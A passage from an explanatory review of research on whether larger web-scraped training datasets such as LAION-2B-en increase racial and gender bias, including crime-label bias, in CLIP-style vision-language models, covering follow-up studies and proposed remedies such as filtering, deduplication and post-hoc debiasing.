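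Birhane and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. They write that batch size, the number of passes through the data and the choice of tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) probably played an important role. In the next sentence they describe a harm that "could be directly attributed to dataset scaling". The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, since its vocabulary is the same size in all fourteen models. But batch size and the number of passes did change along with the dataset, so the evidence supports the first statement rather than the second.

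"The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling" does not check whether CFD photographs occur in the training data. It cites research in which models trained on LAION-400M revealed information about people who appeared in it fewer than 25 times, so a few copies of a photograph might be enough to influence a result. The larger dataset could contain more copies, but it is hard to say whether they would raise or lower the "criminal" rate.

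The label also correlates with facial measurements. If the models respond to wide faces or prominent cheekbones, and these are more common in some of the CFD's groups than in others, then face shape may explain part of the gap between groups. The gap would be just as harmful to the people who receive the label, but it might change with a different selection of faces. Birhane and colleagues recommend a study that compares the CFD's recorded measurements with the models' outputs, which could show how much of the gap remains between people with similarly shaped faces.

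## What have other studies found about data size and bias?

Other teams have tested CLIP-style models with different photographs and measures of bias. They mostly agree that the choice of training data affects bias, but disagree on whether its size does. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured, since few looked at crime-related labels and some did not look at race.

### The same two datasets, other photographs

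The closest follow-up comes from Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*. They took ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14 checkpoints trained on the two LAION datasets from OpenCLIP, the library that Birhane's team had used. They tested them on about 11,000 faces from FairFace and on 4,934 pictures from PATA, a collection that shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories. Their main measure is skew, which for two groups is

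skew = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ lower rate

If a model gives a crime-related label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5. The table shows the average skew over all pairs of racial groups, first for LAION-400M and then for LAION-2B-en, along with the share of all pictures that received a crime-related label.

| Design | Photographs | Racial skew in crime labels | Share with a crime label |
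|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | FairFace | 2.76 → 4.02 | 3% → 3% |
| ViT-L-14 | PATA | 2.18 → 4.64 | 8% → 7% |
| ViT-B-32 | FairFace | 1.64 → 1.30 | 6% → 5% |
| ViT-B-32 | PATA | 0.69 → 1.34 | 8% → 7% |

On FairFace, skew rose in the large design and fell in the small one, the same pattern by model size as in the 2024 paper. On PATA, it rose in both, so the small design's improvement did not hold across both sets of photographs.

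But crime labels stayed rare in the large design, whereas on the Chicago Face Database they had become more common. The model distributed them less evenly. Skew is also unstable when a label is this rare. FairFace has about 1,560 faces per racial group, so a rate of 3% means about 47 labelled faces in an average group. In a group with a much lower rate, a few faces can change the ratio a lot.

In Al Sahili and colleagues' main table, skew rises with data size in 14 of the 24 comparisons between the two LAION datasets and falls in the other 10. The comparisons cover race and gender, crime labels and two kinds of character trait. These results contradict the paper's statement that every bias measure got worse for the LAION models as the data grew. Al Sahili and colleagues also describe the comparison as a clean test of scale, but as in the 2024 paper, the checkpoints can also differ in filtering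 and length of training.

The title refers to their conclusion that the source of the data matters more than the amount. The FairFace results support this. OpenAI's large model had a racial skew of 5.28, so switching to a different dataset of the same size changed the skew about twice as much as moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en. On PATA, though, changing the source made much less difference than increasing the size.

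An earlier test gave the opposite result for the large design. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) measured how fairly models recognise people's occupations in pictures altered with an image generator. In one comparison, the LAION-400M model scored 0.835 and the LAION-2B-en model 0.861 (higher is fairer). The LAION-400M model was again the least fair with ViT-L-14. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. Recognising a nurse or a builder has a right answer, which more examples may help a model find for every group, but a photograph of a face in a grey T-shirt can't show whether the person is a criminal.

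### Surveys of many models

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested whether vision-language models judge faces as people do. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people for 34 attributes, from age to trustworthiness. For each face, they took the model's similarity score for a sentence such as "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and subtracted its score for the opposite description. They then correlated the model's ranking of the faces with the human ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

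Twenty-seven of their 43 models cover every combination of three designs, three dataset sizes (80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs) and three lengths of training. These models come from Cherti and colleagues' experiments, and they address one of the main objections to the 2024 comparison. Dataset size had a detectable effect on how human-like the judgements were, but length of training and model size did not.

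Between 80 million and 400 million pairs, agreement with people rose significantly for about half of the attributes. From 400 million to 2 billion, most differences were not significant, but the correlation for trustworthiness rose from 0.04 to 0.36. Trustworthiness is the attribute on the list closest to "criminal", and neither trait is visible in a face. The set of 80 million pairs is a subset of LAION-2B-en, so the source and filter threshold are also roughly constant between those two sets, and the correlation for trustworthiness rose from −0.06 in the smaller set to 0.36 in the larger. This is some of the best evidence that more data of the same kind can lead a model to judge character from faces, but it does not show which racial groups the models associated with untrustworthiness.

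In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) covered more models and reached a different conclusion about dataset size. They ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-style models trained on 26 datasets. Each test measures whether a model associates one group more than another with pleasant rather than unpleasant words or pictures. They then used a regression to estimate how much the results depended on the family of datasets a model was trained on, dataset size, number of parameters and model design. Only the dataset family was a significant predictor.

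This is at most tentative evidence against the 2024 result. The regression pools tests of race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers are more pleasant than insects, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more prejudice. The analysis also puts both LAION datasets in one family, so the family effect cannot distinguish them. The version of the race test closest to labelling photographs compares pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words. The average model slightly favoured Black people on that test, but a model that does so could still attach the word "criminal" to Black men.

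Wolfe and Ghate both estimated a single effect of dataset size across all designs, so neither regression would have detected the pattern in the 2024 paper. If more data makes large models worse and small ones better, the two effects partly cancel out, and the average could be close to zero.

The largest survey is also the most favourable to more data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 OpenCLIP models on two tasks where a misleading clue can produce a wrong answer. In one, the model decides whether a celebrity is blond, and the hardest cases are usually blond men, because blond hair is associated with women in the pictures. In the other, it classifies cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models trained on more data did better,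 with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars, while the number of parameters was not clearly related to the results for cars.

These correlations cover 24 datasets from many sources, ranging from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Results for the two LAION sets barely differ. For hair, the average worst-group accuracy was 79% for models trained on LAION-400M and 76% for those trained on LAION-2B-en. For cars, it was 60% and 62%. Accuracy varied widely around each average. Sarridis and colleagues did not test race, so their results neither support nor contradict the 2024 finding.

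### Changing the size alone

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came closest to isolating the effect of dataset size. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, they collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion, so the three datasets have the same mix of content. They trained three model designs on each dataset and showed every model 100 billion examples, which meant repeating the smallest dataset 100 times. This removes differences in source, filtering and length of training.

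They measured gender bias by testing whether a model matched randomly chosen ImageNet pictures more closely with "Male" or "Female". The table shows how often "Male" was the closer match.

| Design | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (smallest) | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| H (largest) | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

A hundredfold increase in data changed the result by less than 3 percentage points in every design. In a second test, on FairFace photographs, the models' tendency to link men and women with different jobs, such as "manager" and "secretary", did not weaken when the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs. More data did not clearly worsen the bias, but it also did not remove it, as advocates of larger datasets had hoped it would.

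This makes it less likely that size alone caused the 65-point rise among Black men in the 2024 paper, but doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues did not test race or crime labels. Their smallest dataset was already more than twice the size of LAION-400M, so they could have missed a change at smaller sizes, where Wolfe and colleagues found most of theirs.

### What the captions contain

If the content of the data is responsible, the captions should contain traces of it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find about 200 million people in the dataset's pictures and label their apparent gender and race or ethnicity. They then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

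People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected (+206%), and people who looked Black about one and a half times as often (+51%). Latino people appeared 19% more often than expected, and White and East Asian people both 22% less often. Men were overrepresented by 57%. A model could learn the stereotype from such pairs even if none of the captions were hateful.

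The counts are approximate. The software assigned no race to more than half of the people. Where it did, its labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well, though about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. A crime word in a caption can also refer to a victim or a police officer in the picture.

The captions also do not predict the models' behaviour very well. In the large model trained on LAION-400M, Birhane's team found a higher "criminal" rate for White men than for Latino men, the reverse of what the captions suggest. Radford and colleagues reported that OpenAI's first CLIP model, trained on different data, gave crime-related labels to 19.7% of Middle Eastern faces, compared with 24.9% of White faces. Girrbach and colleagues annotated only LAION-400M, so their figures cannot show whether the link between Black people and crime is stronger in LAION-2B-en,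 which is the comparison needed to test the content explanation.

The researchers did find a numerical link between gender bias in the dataset and in a model trained on it. For each of about 2,300 words for social roles and occupations, they calculated how often the pictures captioned with it showed women rather than men. They then measured whether a CLIP-style model trained on the dataset placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight line fitted to these two measures explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in the model's bias, depending on which photographs they used to test it. They summarise this as 60–70%.

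The 60–70% figure is about gender, not race. It means that words more strongly associated with one gender in the data mostly have a stronger gender association in the model. It doesn't mean that the data caused 60–70% of the model's mistakes. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not White.

### Image generators and chat models

CLIP-style models matter partly because developers build them into other systems. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, uses the text half of one to process the user's request. Girrbach and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each word with two early versions, and found that the gender balance in LAION-400M explained 63% to 64% of the variation in how often the pictures showed women. But these generators were also trained on pictures from LAION-5B, so the bias could have come directly from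 that data rather than through the CLIP component.

To study race, Wolfe and colleagues used a later version, Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, to generate 25 pictures each of White and Black people. They scored the pictures with a program fitted to the human ratings of faces. The pictures of White people scored higher for looking dominant, attractive, happy and electable, with a difference of a full standard deviation for electability. Scores for trustworthiness, the trait that had changed most with dataset size in CLIP, did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that many of these differences came from the generator.

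Chat models that accept pictures often use the image half of a CLIP-style model. Wang and colleagues connected theirs to PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, and found no consistent gain in performance from more data, but did not measure bias in the combined system. A chat model can describe a person in its own words or refuse to judge them, so the "criminal" rate from a forced choice among eight labels is weak evidence of what it would write. To test whether more data makes such systems more biased, researchers would have to build versions that differ only in the CLIP component's training data, and neither team did this for racial bias.

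### Do the proposed remedies work?

In the 2024 paper, Birhane and colleagues recommend that curators document how they filter their data, that datasets and models undergo rigorous audits, and that auditors have legal access to training data. They also advise against using these models for high-stakes decisions.

Later research shows why access to datasets matters. Girrbach and colleagues could count crime words beside faces only because LAION-400M is public. Even then, about 9% of the pictures were no longer available when they collected the data. Nobody outside Google can repeat that count on the 100 billion pairs because the company has not released them.

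Filters need to be documented because they affect more than data quality. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's large CLIP model to select 5 billion well-matched English image-text pairs from their collection. Models trained on these pairs did better on standard tests than models trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size, but worse on tests of cultural diversity and fairness. Wang and colleagues also cite *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of this kind of filter, as finding that it reduces the representation of some demographic groups. If so, raising LAION's filter threshold back to 0.30 might remove some hateful captions but also some images of the people the change was meant to protect.

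Whether better filters reduce bias depends on how we measure it. Some curators select data with data filtering networks, models trained to pick out good image-text pairs. In the survey by Sarridis and colleagues, the largest dataset filtered this way, DFN-5B, was among the best on both tasks, but the smaller DFN-2B did worse than LAION-2B-en on hair. Ghate and colleagues found that models trained on DFN datasets had the highest association bias of all. A filter can help a model recognise a blond man correctly and also strengthen its associations between people and pleasant or unpleasant words. Developers who look only at accuracy would choose this data without noticing the stronger associations.

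A developer doesn't have to accept weaker filtering to get a good model, though. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) kept the training code and computation fixed and varied only the dataset. After seeing about 13 billion examples, ViT-L-14 reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on 1.4 billion carefully filtered image-text pairs, and 73.1% when trained on LAION-2B-en. They also blurred the faces in their data, with little effect on performance. Blurring would be useful for testing how much of the link with crime a model learns from faces, but high accuracy alone does not show that blurring removes the link.

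Removing near-duplicate pictures is another common step, mainly to save computation. *FairDeDup* (2024) modifies a standard deduplication method to reduce its harmful effects on fairness. Models trained on the resulting version of LAION-400M were consistently fairer on FairFace and another set of pictures of people than models trained on data from the standard method, and they did just as well on the usual CLIP tests. Rebalancing data also helps with languages. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of seven rare languages to 1% each, performance improved significantly in those languages and fell slightly in common ones.

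Correcting a finished model takes less computation than retraining it, but is less reliable. Al Sahili and colleagues tried three methods that change how a model represents the text of the labels. On FairFace, the large LAION-2B-en model had a racial skew of 4.02 in crime labels. SANER reduced it to 2.93, but Bias Prompts and Prompt Array raised it to 6.84 and 6.64. Bias Prompts also increased the share of faces given a crime-related label from 3% to 14%. On PATA, however, Bias Prompts reduced the skew from 4.64 to 3.48, while SANER raised it to 5.00. A developer who chose a method by its results on one set of photographs could therefore make the model more biased on another.
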